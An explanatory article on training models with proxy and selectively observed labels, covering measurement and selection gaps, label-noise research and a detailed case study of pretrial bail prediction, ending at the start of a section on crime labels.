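# Ground Truth and Proxy Labels: Training Models When the True Outcome Cannot Be Observed

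## Labels, true outcomes and the two gaps between them

Supervised learning is machine learning from examples that come with answers. A developer gathers past cases, describes each one by a set of recorded features (age, address, test results, the words in a message) and attaches a label, which is the value the model should learn to predict. Training adjusts the model until its predictions are close to the labels. The model then predicts labels for new cases that have only features, and people use those predictions to decide whom to inspect, whom to treat or which comment to delete.

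During training, the model learns only from those features and labels. If a hospital's records mark a sick patient as healthy, training rewards the model for predicting "healthy". Practitioners often call their labels "ground truth", but this means only that the developer has decided to treat them as correct.

### Direct and proxy labels

Google's *Datasets*, a training page for developers, defines a direct label as one identical to the prediction the developer wants, and a proxy label as one that is similar but not identical. In its example, a company wants to mail helmet coupons to bicycle owners. A column called "bicycle owner" would be a direct label. Without that column, the company might use "recently bought a bicycle" or a subscription to a cycling magazine. Both are decent proxies, although some people buy bicycles as gifts. Google advises developers to prefer a direct label where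 one exists, because a model trained on a proxy is only as useful as the link between the proxy and the real target.

The distinction between direct and proxy labels is a little less firm than it sounds. A direct label is meant to record the outcome itself, but it can still be wrong. The "bicycle owner" column, for example, may come from an old survey, and some respondents may have sold their bicycles since. A proxy has the further problem that even a perfectly accurate record of purchases doesn't record ownership.

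*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) distinguishes two problems with labels that often occur together. A construct gap arises when the label measures something other than the quantity of interest. Human labelling bias arises when the people who supply the labels systematically disfavour a group. An employer who uses promotions to measure skill has both problems, because promotion is not the same as skill and managers decide who is promoted.

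### The two gaps

Four symbols are enough to state the problem exactly:

- X is the set of recorded features of a case.
- Y* is the true outcome, the thing the user wants to know.
- Y is the label, the value in the record.
- S equals 1 if the record contains a label for the case, and 0 if it does not.

The expression E[Y | X] means the average of Y among cases with features X. For a yes-or-no outcome, coded 1 and 0, that average is the fraction of those cases where the outcome is "yes".

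The single number with the smallest average squared error over a group of cases is the group's mean. A model trained with squared error on plenty of data therefore heads towards the mean label at each X, and it can only compute that mean over cases that have labels. Its target is E[Y | X, S=1]. The user wants E[Y* | X]. To see where the difference comes from, add and subtract the true rate among the labelled cases:

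E[Y | X, S=1] − E[Y* | X] = measurement gap + selection gap

measurement gap = E[Y | X, S=1] − E[Y* | X, S=1]

selection gap = E[Y* | X, S=1] − E[Y* | X]

The measurement gap is the difference between recorded labels and true outcomes for the same cases. The selection gap is the difference between true outcomes for the labelled cases and true outcomes for all cases.

Suppose a city has 1,000 restaurants that look identical in the city's records, and 300 of them have rats. The true rate is 30%. Inspectors visit by appointment, and owners who have seen rats put the appointment off. Of the 500 restaurants that inspectors visit, 100 have rats, a rate of 20%. The inspectors overlook the rats in 40 of those and record the other 60, so the recorded rate is 12%. A model trained on the inspection file will predict 12%, which is 18 points below the true rate. Of those 18 points, 8 arise because inspectors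 overlook rats (20 minus 12) and 10 because of which restaurants they visited (30 minus 20).

A second, more careful inspection of the same 500 restaurants would close the first gap but would not narrow the second. Closing the second requires evidence about the other 500, where the rate is 40%.

The two gaps can also have opposite signs, in which case closing only one can make the model worse. Suppose inspectors instead follow up complaints, so that 200 of the 500 restaurants they visit have rats, and they find rats in 150. The recorded rate is now 30%, which happens to equal the city's true rate. If the city then trains its inspectors to find every infestation, the recorded rate rises to 40% and the model becomes less accurate.

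All of this assumes that Y* exists for the unlabelled cases. A restaurant either has rats or doesn't, whether or not anyone looks. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also allows for outcomes that are undefined unless a decision-maker accepts the person. For example, an applicant whom a university rejects has no final grade there. In such cases Y* has to mean what would have happened under a different decision, which is harder to observe and sometimes harder to define.

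### Why a label is missing

Statisticians sort missing data by what determines the missingness, and the sorting tells a developer whether the selection gap is zero.

Labels are missing completely at random when S does not depend on anything about the case. If the city chose its 500 restaurants by lottery, the visited restaurants would differ from the rest only by chance, and the selection gap would disappear.

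Labels are missing at random when, among cases with the same X, S does not depend on Y*. The name is confusing because the condition is weaker than it suggests, and S may still depend on the recorded features. For example, inspectors might visit most restaurants in the old town and few in the suburbs. If the file records the district, and the choice of restaurants within each district does not depend on whether they have rats, the selection gap is zero at every X.

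Labels are missing not at random when S still depends on Y* after taking X into account. The labels missing because owners put off their appointments are an example, since the file doesn't record what those owners have seen in the kitchen.

Even in the middle case, a model's error rate on labelled cases can differ from its error rate on all cases. Suppose two districts have 1,000 restaurants each. Inspectors visit 80% of the first and 20% of the second, and the model errs on 10% of restaurants in the first and 30% in the second. Its error rate is 14% among the 1,000 visited restaurants but 20% across all 2,000. The standard correction weights each labelled case by one divided by its probability of having a label. Each visited restaurant then counts 1.25 times in the first district and 5 times in the second, which gives a weighted error rate of 20%.

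*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) builds on this correction for models that will also be used in a new population, such as another hospital. The method makes four assumptions. For the move to the new population, it assumes that the features predict the outcome in the same way in both populations, and that the two populations overlap enough in the kinds of case they contain. For the labels, it assumes that every kind of case has some chance of getting one, which an analyst can partly check. It also assumes that selection depends only on recorded features, which an analyst can't test from the data because the test would require the missing outcomes.

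If selection also depends on something outside the file, the data generally give only a range of possible answers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this problem for a decision-maker, such as a judge, who sees more than the file contains. If labels were instead missing at random, with enough overlap between labelled and unlabelled cases, the data would allow a single estimate. The range can be wide. In the restaurant example, even with perfect inspectors, the city knows only that 100 of the 500 restaurants visited have rats. Anywhere from none to all of the other 500 could have them too, so the true rate is between 10% and 60%. Narrowing that range requires an assumption or new evidence.

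### Random errors and systematic errors

Some wrong labels do more damage than others. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled image of a handwritten digit, and their network still classified more than 90% of test images correctly. If 100 random labels are spread evenly over ten digits, about ten are correct by chance. Together with the original label, that gives the right digit about 11 labels and each wrong digit about 10, a difference large enough for the network to learn from if it has enough data.

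Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, give the general rule. With c classes, and a share ε of labels flipped evenly to the wrong classes, the recorded probability of each class is

true probability × (1 − cε/(c−1)) + ε/(c−1)

The same linear function transforms the probability of every class. The most probable class stays the most probable as long as the function's slope is positive. With c classes, the slope is positive until the label error rate ε reaches (c−1)/c, which is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two.

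Random label errors still do some harm. They preserve the ranking of cases but distort the model's predicted probabilities, especially for rare events. If clerks flip 10% of yes-or-no labels at random, a true risk of 30% becomes a recorded 34%, and a true risk of 2% becomes 11.6%.

Label errors that are more common in one class also shift the correct cut-off. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) simulated 60,000 cases and trained a model on corrupted labels. With 20% of positives and 20% of negatives mislabelled, the model reached 75% accuracy against the true outcomes, close to the 77% of a model trained on the true outcomes. With 40% of positives and no negatives mislabelled, accuracy fell to 51%. If 40% of positives are recorded as negatives, a recorded probability of 50% corresponds to a true one of 83%, so a model with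 its cut-off at 50% predicts "no" far too often. This would not affect a user who only ranks cases.

Label errors are much more harmful when they depend on the features. Oyen and colleagues flipped labels in the regions where the true class was clearest, changing each to the second most likely class. Accuracy dropped significantly with only 10 or 20% of labels wrong. Scattered errors average out across similar cases, but errors that cluster in one kind of case can outnumber the correct labels there, and the model learns them like any other pattern.

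*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) gives a test for label bias when the label is a consequence of the true outcome, as a diagnosis is of a disease. The label is unbiased between groups if group membership carries no further information about it once the true outcome is known. Inspectors' reports would pass this test if they missed 40% of infestations in every district, but not if they missed 20% in one district and 60% in another, even if the overall number of misses were the same. When the proxy instead causes the outcome, as truancy may cause dropping out of school, group membership should carry no further information about the outcome once the proxy is known.

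The pattern of a label's errors can cause more bias than their number. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) measures both effects for an AI-generated label for whether a job posting is remote. The study kept the number of missed remote postings fixed and reassigned the misses at random, repeating the draw 100 times. About two thirds of the bias in the resulting regression came from which postings the label missed, and one third from how many it missed. This is a single dataset and the split will differ elsewhere, but the result suggests that an error rate alone is a poor guide to how far a label can be trusted.

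### What a held-out test cannot check

Developers normally test a model by setting some labelled cases aside, training on the rest and scoring the model on the cases it has not seen. This held-out test is good at catching a model that has memorised its training examples. But the held-out cases come from the same file as the training cases, so they have the same kind of label, Y, and all have S=1. The test therefore measures how close the model is to E[Y | X, S=1] and cannot detect either gap.

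Evaluation on held-out inspection records can even give a better score to the worse model. In the first set of restaurants, the recorded rate is 12% and the true rate is 30%. A model that predicts 12% has an average squared error of 0.106 on those records. A model that predicts the true rate of 30% has an error of 0.138, about 31% worse, so a developer who follows the usual procedure will reject the correct model.

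More data of the same kind won't help. In the simulation by Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, the models trained without correcting for label errors had stopped improving by 50,000 cases.

Researchers have measured the effect directly in medical imaging, where the same scans sometimes have two sets of labels. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) used breast MRI scans of 1,506 patients. Each scan had one tumour outline from expert radiologists and another from an automated tool that did worse on younger women. On a scale from 0 to 1, their model's accuracy differed by 0.040 between the best- and worst-served age groups when they judged it by the expert outlines. The gap appeared 40% larger, at 0.056, when they judged the same model by the automated outlines, an effect they call a "biased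 ruler". Training on the automated outlines widened the real gap to 0.066.

Biased labels can overstate the gap between two groups in one case and understate it in another, which rules out a simple correction. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) deliberately shrank the face outlines of a growing share of the women. As that share rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between men and women measured against the faulty outlines fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0. With all the women's outlines shrunk, two training methods designed to resist random label noise left a true gap of about 21 points, the same as ordinary training. The researchers' own method cut the true gap to about 9 points, but it relies on identifying a group whose labels are cleaner.

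### Decisions that change the outcome

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains why the usual test falls short by splitting model-building into two steps. In the measurement step, the developer chooses a recorded quantity to stand for Y*. In the prediction step, a model learns to predict that quantity from X. Held-out data can check only the prediction step, because they don't include Y*. Most developers take the measurement step without noticing.

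Their framework represents the process that produces a dataset as a causal diagram. Besides X, Y* and Y, the diagram includes D, the decision that a person or an algorithm made about the case, and Z, unrecorded information that the human decision-maker had but the model does not. Arrows run from X and Z to the decision. Often another arrow runs from the decision to the outcome and its label, and whether that arrow exists is central to the framework.

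Without it, the outcome is decision-independent. The number of calories in a meal, for example, doesn't change when someone guesses it. In this case the framework leaves only one problem, outcome measurement error, which is another name for the measurement gap. Unrecorded information may even be useful, since a person who sees Z can correct a model that uses only X.

With the arrow, the outcome is decision-dependent, and four more problems can arise:

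- **Intervention effects:** the decision changes what happens.
- **Selective labels:** the decision determines whose outcome enters the record.
- **Selection bias:** X or Z influenced past decisions, so the labelled cases are unrepresentative.
- **Confounding:** unrecorded information influenced both the decision and the outcome. A judge's impression of a defendant who then goes to jail could do this.

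Selective labels make S equal 0 for some cases. The labels for those cases are missing at random if the decisions depended only on recorded features, but confounding makes them missing not at random.

Intervention effects can mislead a model even when every outcome is recorded accurately, so they seem at first to belong to neither gap. Suppose certain students have a 60% chance of failing without a tutor and a 20% chance with one, and their school has always given them tutors. A model trained on the school's records learns that these students fail 20% of the time and rates them low-risk. If the school relies on that rating, it will take their tutors away.

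The mistake was not specifying which outcome Y* stood for. The school wants to know whether a student would fail without a tutor, which statisticians call a potential outcome. Under that definition, the records of tutored students don't contain Y*, so only untutored students have a usable label. The problem is then a selection gap, and an extreme one here because the school has no untutored students of this kind.

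A decision can also change how accurately the label measures the outcome. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues re-examined medical spending as a proxy for need and found a false positive rate of 37% among patients outside a special care programme and 64% among those enrolled, so a single error rate for the whole population would be inaccurate for both groups. The difference is consistent with closer supervision increasing spending.

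Research on how people work with algorithms has mostly left out these complications. In 66 of the 72 experiments covered by the *Ground(less) Truth* review, researchers treated the label as the truth, gave the human and the model the same information, and assumed that decisions did not affect outcomes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that deployed systems sometimes fail to improve people's outcomes even when the models are accurate on their training data. Possible reasons include faulty labels and staff who ignore the predictions.

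A developer can check the measurement step in some ways, though none is conclusive. One is to train on one proxy and see whether the predictions also track other plausible proxies. Another is to work out how large the label's errors would have to be before a conclusion no longer held. The check that takes the least work is a thought experiment called the Oracle Test. The developer imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what would still be worrying about using it, which identifies concerns other than predictive accuracy.

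### How developers choose a label

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care and found that they mostly started with the data their organisation already had and looked for a column that could serve as the label. Textbooks on measurement recommend the opposite order, defining the concept first and then collecting data to fit it. The data scientists weighed validity, meaning whether the label captures the intended concept, against how well a model could predict the label, how simple it was to explain, whether other sites recorded it, and how much it cost.

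When validity and predictive accuracy competed, interviewees usually compromised on validity. One would drop a project if the model scored below 0.7 on a standard measure of ranking accuracy, but validity had no comparable threshold. Another set out to predict heart complications in diabetic patients, found them hard to predict, and switched to kidney function, which was so closely related to the input measurements that the model's success was hard to interpret. That project was meant to demonstrate a method, and the interviewee would have been stricter about a clinical tool.

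Developers may also use a proxy because the true outcome is difficult or slow to measure. The developer of a mathematics tutoring platform had reliable reading test scores from only a few schools, and thought further testing would take too much classroom time. It used students' performance on an early lesson as a proxy for reading ability and checked the proxy against the scores it had. When an outcome is slow to appear, developers must either wait for it or use a proxy. A direct label for ten-year heart risk, for example, takes ten years to obtain.

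Official definitions also matter because a developer who uses a category already defined in a statute or coding manual does not have to argue for a new definition, even if the existing one was written for billing or prosecution. Human medicine has standard disease codes, but a data scientist working on animal health had no equivalent. He or she went through 20 to 30 rounds with vets to define individual diseases and accepted that about 10% of cases might still be wrong. In education, a developer of essay-scoring software had former teachers explain individual scores, partly because a school or university might have to defend a score in legal proceedings.

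Only one of the 15 described giving up on a project because of a flaw in the labels that no workaround could fix. The model was meant to flag patients in a general clinic who were at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results accurately. Then the data scientist noticed that the patients with test results were the ones who had already looked ill to a doctor.

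## Bail: what detained defendants would have done

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides where the defendant will wait while the case is pending. The judge can release the defendant outright, order detention, or set bail, a sum of money the defendant must put up to go free. Under the law, the judge's task is to predict what the defendant would do if released, not to determine guilt or punishment. In most places, this means predicting two kinds of pretrial misconduct: missing a court date and committing a new crime.

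Courts record missed court dates directly, so this label is close to the event, though it doesn't separate defendants who fled from those who forgot. New crimes enter the record only when police catch someone, so the usual label is another arrest. Defendants in jail have no opportunity to miss a court date or commit a new crime, so the court file has no outcome for the people whom judges thought too risky to release or who couldn't pay bail.

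In the notation of the first section, Y* is whether a defendant would commit misconduct if released, and S equals 1 for defendants who were released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this situation, though economists had worked on selectively observed outcomes since the 1970s. Bail is more complicated because the model is supposed to improve on the same judges whose decisions hide the outcomes. If a model disagrees with a judge about a detained defendant, there is no recorded outcome to show which of them was right.

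### The New York model

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) is the best-known attempt to compare the two. It uses data on arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013, excluding cases that police handled with a ticket or that ended at the first hearing. This left 758,027 defendants whom a judge had to decide whether to release. Judges released 73.6% of them. Of those released, 15.2% missed a court date and 25.8% were rearrested before their case ended.

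New York, unlike most states, told its judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers therefore trained their model on failure to appear, which they call "crime" for convenience. When they report that an algorithm could cut crime in New York by a quarter, they mean a quarter fewer missed court appearances.

The model uses gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. Its features are the current charge, the defendant's criminal record (including earlier failures to appear) and age. The researchers trained it only on released defendants, because the others had no labels. They then used it to score all 110,938 defendants in a test set, including those in jail.

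A developer would normally check such a model on the released defendants in the test set. The model's AUC on that group was 0.707, meaning that it gives a randomly chosen defendant who missed court a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not about 71% of the time. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that one can learn almost nothing from this figure about whether the model would improve decisions, because that depends on how well judges already rank defendants. Even a very accurate model could not help judges who ranked them perfectly, though a poor one could help if judges decided by coin toss.

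Judges and the model disagreed most about the defendants with the highest scores. For the riskiest 1%, the model predicted a 62.6% chance of missing court, yet judges released 48.5% of them. The judges do not seem to have known which members of this group were safe, because 56.3% of those they released missed court, a little below the model's prediction but almost four times the average for released defendants. Of those released from this group, 62.7% were arrested again, 4.8% for murder, rape or robbery.

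Or perhaps the judges knew how risky these people were and released them anyway, because they thought jail was justified only for someone even riskier. This explanation is harder to dismiss, because without labels for the people the judges jailed, we can't tell whether they were riskier.

### How much the released reveal about the jailed

Without any assumptions, we can't infer from the released defendants how many of the jailed would have missed court, just as we couldn't generalize from the inspected restaurants to the rest of the city. Suppose judges release 80% of defendants and 15% of those miss court. The worst-case bounds on the rate for all defendants are then 12%, if nobody in jail would have missed court, and 32%, if all of them would have. For New York, where 73.6% were released and 15.2% of those missed court, the bounds are about 11% and 38%.

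These bounds are too wide to support the claim that a model would do better than a judge at the same release rate. To keep that rate, the model has to jail some people the judge released and release an equal number the judge jailed. In the worst case, everyone the judge jailed would miss court if released, so no such swap can reduce the number of missed appearances.

The range shrinks when several judges draw from the same pool of defendants. In many courthouses, each case goes to whichever judge is working that day. If the schedule is unrelated to who the defendants are, the judges have comparable caseloads, and a lenient judge will release some defendants similar to those a strict judge detains. The outcomes of those released defendants partly show what the strict judge's detainees would have done.

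Suppose two such judges each have 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 miss court. Based on each judge's own cases alone, between 12 and 42 of the strict judge's defendants would miss court if all were released, and between 18 and 28 of the lenient judge's. The two groups differ only by chance, so the narrower range applies to both.

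### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* uses the same difference between judges to compare a model with a human, by a method called contraction. It starts with the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes are all recorded. The analyst ranks them by the model's predicted risk and treats the 20 with the highest predicted risk as detained, leaving 70 free to match the strict judge's release rate. The analyst then counts how many of those 70 missed court.

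Suppose that 11 of the 20 people the model ranked highest had missed court. Jailing them would leave 7 failures among 70 released defendants, compared with 12 under the strict judge. The strict judge jailed 20 more people than the lenient judge and prevented 6 failures. Jailing the model's 20 instead would have prevented 11, and jailing 20 people chosen at random from the lenient judge's list would have prevented about 4.

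The attraction of the method is that nobody has to guess what a jailed person would have done. The exercise only ever moves people from release to jail, and the outcome of that move is known because a person in jail can't miss court by fleeing. It does need several assumptions, though:

- **Comparable caseloads.** Assignment to judges has to be as good as random, at least within a given courthouse and period.
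- **Different release rates.** If all judges released the same share, there would be nothing to contract.
- **No knock-on effects.** Jailing one person must not change what the others do. This is reasonable for missed court dates, and less so for crimes, where someone else may take the jailed person's place.
- **Similar screening by lenient judges.** The 7 failures belong to a joint policy, in which the lenient judge jails the first 10 people and the model picks the next 20. To credit the model alone, one has to assume that the lenient judge was not unusually good at picking those 10.

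Contraction also can't evaluate a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge does, or one that releases anyone that judge detained.

Kleinberg and colleagues applied the idea to New York. They compared judges only within the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, where defendants' recorded features did not appear to vary with the judge's leniency. They kept the 577 combinations with at least five judges and sorted the judges in each into five groups by release rate. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants. The other four groups' release rates were 6.6 to 22.3 percentage points lower.

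Comparing lenient and strict judges tests whether judges merely set a high bar for detention. If they agree about who is risky and differ only in how much risk they accept, the additional people whom strict judges jail should be the riskiest of those the lenient judges release. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have chosen all the additional people it jailed from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only 33.2% came from that group. The rest came from across the risk distribution, including people with low predicted risk.

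On average, the four stricter groups of judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group and had 18.7% fewer missed court appearances. If they had jailed defendants in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing 6.3 points more than the most lenient group, or a 32.9% reduction by jailing the full 13.0 points more. The stricter judges did better than random selection would have, but much worse than the model. I don't think a high bar for detention can explain that pattern, because the bar is the only thing the comparison allows to vary.

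### Releasing people whom judges had jailed

Contraction can only add people to the jail population. Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a policy that ranks all defendants by predicted risk and releases the lowest-risk defendants first, including some whom judges had jailed. The outcomes of these jailed defendants were never observed, so the researchers filled them in from released defendants with similar recorded features.

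The simulated policy reduced missed court appearances by 24.7% while releasing the same share of defendants as the judges did. It could instead cut the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4%, or by about 42%, without increasing missed appearances. Both results assume that judges would always follow the ranking, which nobody had tested. Machine learning accounted for only part of the gain, since a simple logistic regression also did better than the judges.

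The simulation treats labels as missing at random, as if jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded features. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example of how this could fail. Suppose some young defendants have gang tattoos that judges can see but that are not in the file, and judges never release anyone who has one. Outcomes are then recorded only for young defendants without tattoos. The simulation would assign their low failure rate to the tattooed defendants in jail and would badly underestimate how often those defendants would fail if released.

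*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, by De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, argues that standard corrections for sample selection often fail on selective labels, even when the file contains everything the judge saw. If judges always jail a certain kind of defendant, that kind has no labelled cases, so a method that gives extra weight to rare labelled cases cannot correct for their absence. The paper proposes adding data that draws on the consistency of expert decisions, but a model that learns from a unanimous mistake will repeat it.

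A second dataset, covering 151,461 people facing felony charges in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009, gave similar results. Most of these counties ask judges to consider public safety as well as flight risk, so the label counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct. Judges released 52.5% of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 76.6% of those released missed court or were arrested again. Ranking defendants by predicted risk would have reduced misconduct by 18.8% at the same release rate, or jailing by 24.5% at the same rate of misconduct. But this dataset does not identify the judges, so the researchers could not compare lenient and strict judges as they had in New York. The national gains depend on the outcomes filled in for jailed defendants, and are weaker evidence than the New York results.

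### Whether judges know something the file omits

Judges have information that the model lacks. They see how defendants behave and dress in court, and they know every charge, while the researchers had details of only the most serious one. If judges use this information well, the people they jail are riskier than the model predicts, and the simulated gains are too large. Kleinberg and colleagues tested for this in several ways.

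The researchers first checked whether the most lenient judges were better than others at spotting hidden risk. If so, the people those judges released would be safer than similar-looking people released by stricter judges, and a model trained only on the lenient judges' releases would predict too few failures among the stricter judges' releases. But the model's predictions closely matched the actual rates. The researchers also compared periods in which the same judge released more or fewer people than usual. After accounting for recorded features, they found no measurable difference in how often the released defendants missed court.

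In another test, the researchers trained a model to predict from a defendant's recorded features whether a judge would jail them, without showing it any outcomes. When a judge departs from the prediction, something outside the recorded features must be responsible. If this were useful information, the judges should have outperformed the model, but they did worse. The second most lenient fifth of judges reduced missed appearances by 9.9% compared with the most lenient fifth. Jailing the same number of people in order of their predicted likelihood of being jailed would have reduced missed appearances by 13.4%.

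Part of that advantage could come from averaging many judges' opinions, because the average of many guesses often beats a single guess. So the researchers built separate models for individual judges with at least 5,000 cases, and these also beat the real decisions. On average, whatever moved judges away from their usual pattern made their decisions worse, though some judges may still have known something important in some cases.

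The most direct check was to assume that the objection is right and recalculate. At each level of predicted risk, the researchers found the share of defendants that the most lenient judges released. They assumed that this share would miss court at the predicted rate and that anyone released beyond it would certainly miss court. Even then, 58.3% of the reduction in missed appearances and 44.2% of the reduction in jailing remained, which lowers the headline figures to roughly 14% and 19%.

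These are much better than the assumption-free bounds, under which no gain was certain. The difference comes from the lenient judges, who released many defendants whom other judges would have jailed, so those defendants' outcomes are known. It also helps that most of the simulated gain came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, since their outcomes were recorded too.

A related approach is to test whether any unrecorded information could make a judge's decisions consistent. Suppose a judge releases some defendants with long records, and 60% of them miss court. The same judge jails half of all first-time defendants. Other judges release 90% of first-time defendants, and 10% of those released, or 9% of all first-time defendants, miss court. Even if everyone those judges jailed would also have missed court, the total would be 19% of first-time defendants. If all of that 19%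 were in the half that this judge jailed, 38% of that half would miss court. The judge has therefore released people who miss court 60% of the time while jailing people who would miss it at most 38% of the time. No private knowledge about the defendants can justify this, although a judge who thinks a missed date matters far more in a first-time case could still defend it.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan tested the New York decisions for systematic prediction mistakes, while allowing for judges' own preferences and information from outside the file. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, at least 32% of the city's judges made decisions that no such preferences or information could explain. The true share could be higher, because the test cannot distinguish some mistakes from the use of outside information. Most judges may still have used what they saw sensibly.

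When judges already receive a risk score, the same question arises about the cases in which they override it. The fair comparison is between the judge's misconduct rate and the algorithm's at the same release rate, because a judge who overrides the score to jail more people will have fewer missed court dates for that reason alone. If the judge agrees with the algorithm's ranking and only prefers a different release rate, the two misconduct rates will be equal. A lower rate for the judge means that the overrides contain real information, and a higher rate means that they add mistakes. The algorithm would release some people the judge jailed, so its misconduct rate has to be estimated partly from other judges' cases.

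### Other things judges may care about

A model could also predict missed court dates better than judges because the judges had other goals. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias, a problem with the choice of label that is separate from the missing outcomes. They chose to study bail partly because the law defines the judge's task narrowly. Sentencing also involves predicting reoffending, but its aims include retribution and deterrence, so better predictions would not show that the sentences were wrong.

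New York judges may have considered public safety even though the law barred them from doing so. If they did, the model still did better than they did on that measure. In the simulation, ranking defendants by their risk of missing court reduced new arrests by 11.1% and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. The choice of label still mattered a good deal, because a model trained on those serious violent offences reduced the rate of arrests for them by 57.3%, from 1.4% to 0.6%, at the same release rate.

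Judges may also have cared about the racial make-up of the jail population. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of the people in jail under the judges' decisions and 90.1% under the model's ranking. When the researchers barred the simulated policy from jailing more Black or more Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it kept almost all of the gain.

Kleinberg and colleagues relied on a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia to address aims that nobody recorded, such as keeping a parent at home or a worker in a job. Eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on a statistical prediction, and their decisions moved towards the guidelines. Kleinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges had not already been doing what they thought best. That reading seems generous, because judges may follow official guidelines simply because they are official.

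### Estimating misconduct by race

To tell whether a model treats similar people alike, one has to compare defendants who would behave the same way if released, rather than the number of people jailed from each group. But nobody knows how the people in jail would behave. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) presents a way to make the comparison without knowing each defendant's outcome. It uses 595,186 New York cases from the same period, spread over 268 judges, and counts a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct.

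This method estimates how often defendants would miss court if a judge released everyone, which would leave no selection gap. Few judges come close to that, but the estimate can be extrapolated from the trend among the others. In the earlier example, 17.1% of the strict judge's released defendants missed court (12 of 70), and 20% of the lenient judge's did (18 of 90). A straight line through these two points reaches about 21.4% at a release rate of 100%. This gives a single estimate within the worst-case range of 18% to 28%, but it depends on an assumption about the shape of the line.

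Arnold and colleagues fitted such curves separately for each race, with one point per judge. They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. Any difference in how readily police arrest people of each race would affect these estimates, because the method does not correct for it.

They then trained a model much like the one by Kleinberg and colleagues, without race as a feature, and set it to recommend release for 73% of defendants, the city's actual rate. Call μ the share of a racial group that would commit misconduct, and ρ the share that would commit misconduct and that the model would nevertheless release. The second round of curves estimates ρ. The two quantities give the release rates that matter:

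release rate among those who would commit misconduct = ρ / μ

release rate among those who would not = (overall release rate − ρ) / (1 − μ)

With ρ at 0.226 for white defendants and 0.213 for Black defendants, the first formula gives the model's release rates among people who would have committed misconduct as about 65% for white defendants and 49% for Black defendants. Among people who would not have, the release rate was also higher for white defendants, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

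The gap averaged 7.9 percentage points across both kinds of defendant. The raw difference in recommended release rates was 10.4 points, so about three quarters of it remained after comparing people with the same potential for misconduct. A simpler regression model had a gap of 6.7 points, which suggests that the disparity was not limited to one algorithm.

If Arnold and colleagues had used only released defendants, as most audits do, their estimate would have been 1.2 points lower, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. They conclude that selection had little effect here. New York judges release nearly three quarters of defendants, and some judges release many more, so the curves don't have to extend far. In a court that jailed most defendants, the curves would have to extend further, and selection could matter more. The correction also applies only to the measurement, since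 the model was still trained on released defendants.

### What can be established without trusting the judges' selection

Designs based on judge assignment need many judges, a rota that assigns cases without regard to the defendant, and data that identify the judge in each case, which the national dataset lacked. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, a draft from October 2026, examines what an analyst can still conclude about a model's accuracy and fairness without any of these, however judges chose whom to release.

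Each possible algorithm has an error rate for one group, an error rate for another, and some degree of unequal treatment between them. The frontier of interest consists of the algorithms that can't be improved on one of these three measures without getting worse on another. Knowing whether an algorithm is on the frontier can be legally useful. US employment law, for example, can prohibit a selection procedure if an alternative would serve the employer equally well and harm a protected group less.

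Missing outcomes make it uncertain where the algorithm and every rival stand on accuracy and fairness. The draft addresses this problem when accuracy is measured by the share of wrong classifications and fairness by the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The fairness measure doesn't depend on outcomes, so it is known exactly even when most labels are missing.

An analyst can then check whether any way of filling in the missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier. If none would, the method produces a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the jailed defendants would have done.

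Suppose judges release 90% of a certain kind of defendant, and 5% of those released miss court. Even if everyone detained would have missed court, the total would be only 14.5%. An algorithm that classifies all these defendants as likely to miss court is therefore wrong about at least 85.5% of them, so reversing that classification is guaranteed to improve accuracy, whatever the detained defendants would have done. If the algorithm makes similar mistakes in both groups, correcting them in the right proportions improves accuracy for each group without widening the gap in their release rates.

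The guarantee no longer holds when judges jail most of a group. If they release only 20% of the group and a quarter of those miss court, the group's true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 85%, and either classification might be the better one. The method can then narrow the range where the frontier might lie but can't locate it. For other measures of accuracy and fairness, the draft instead assumes that labels are missing at random.

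## Crime: offences that count only when someone is arrested

Courts in most US states use risk assessment tools to estimate how likely a person is to commit another offence. As in the bail data, the usual label is rearrest, meaning whether police arrested the person again within a fixed period, such as two years after release. This label is missing for people in jail, and it is unreliable for people who go free because many offences never lead to an arrest.

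### From offences to arrests

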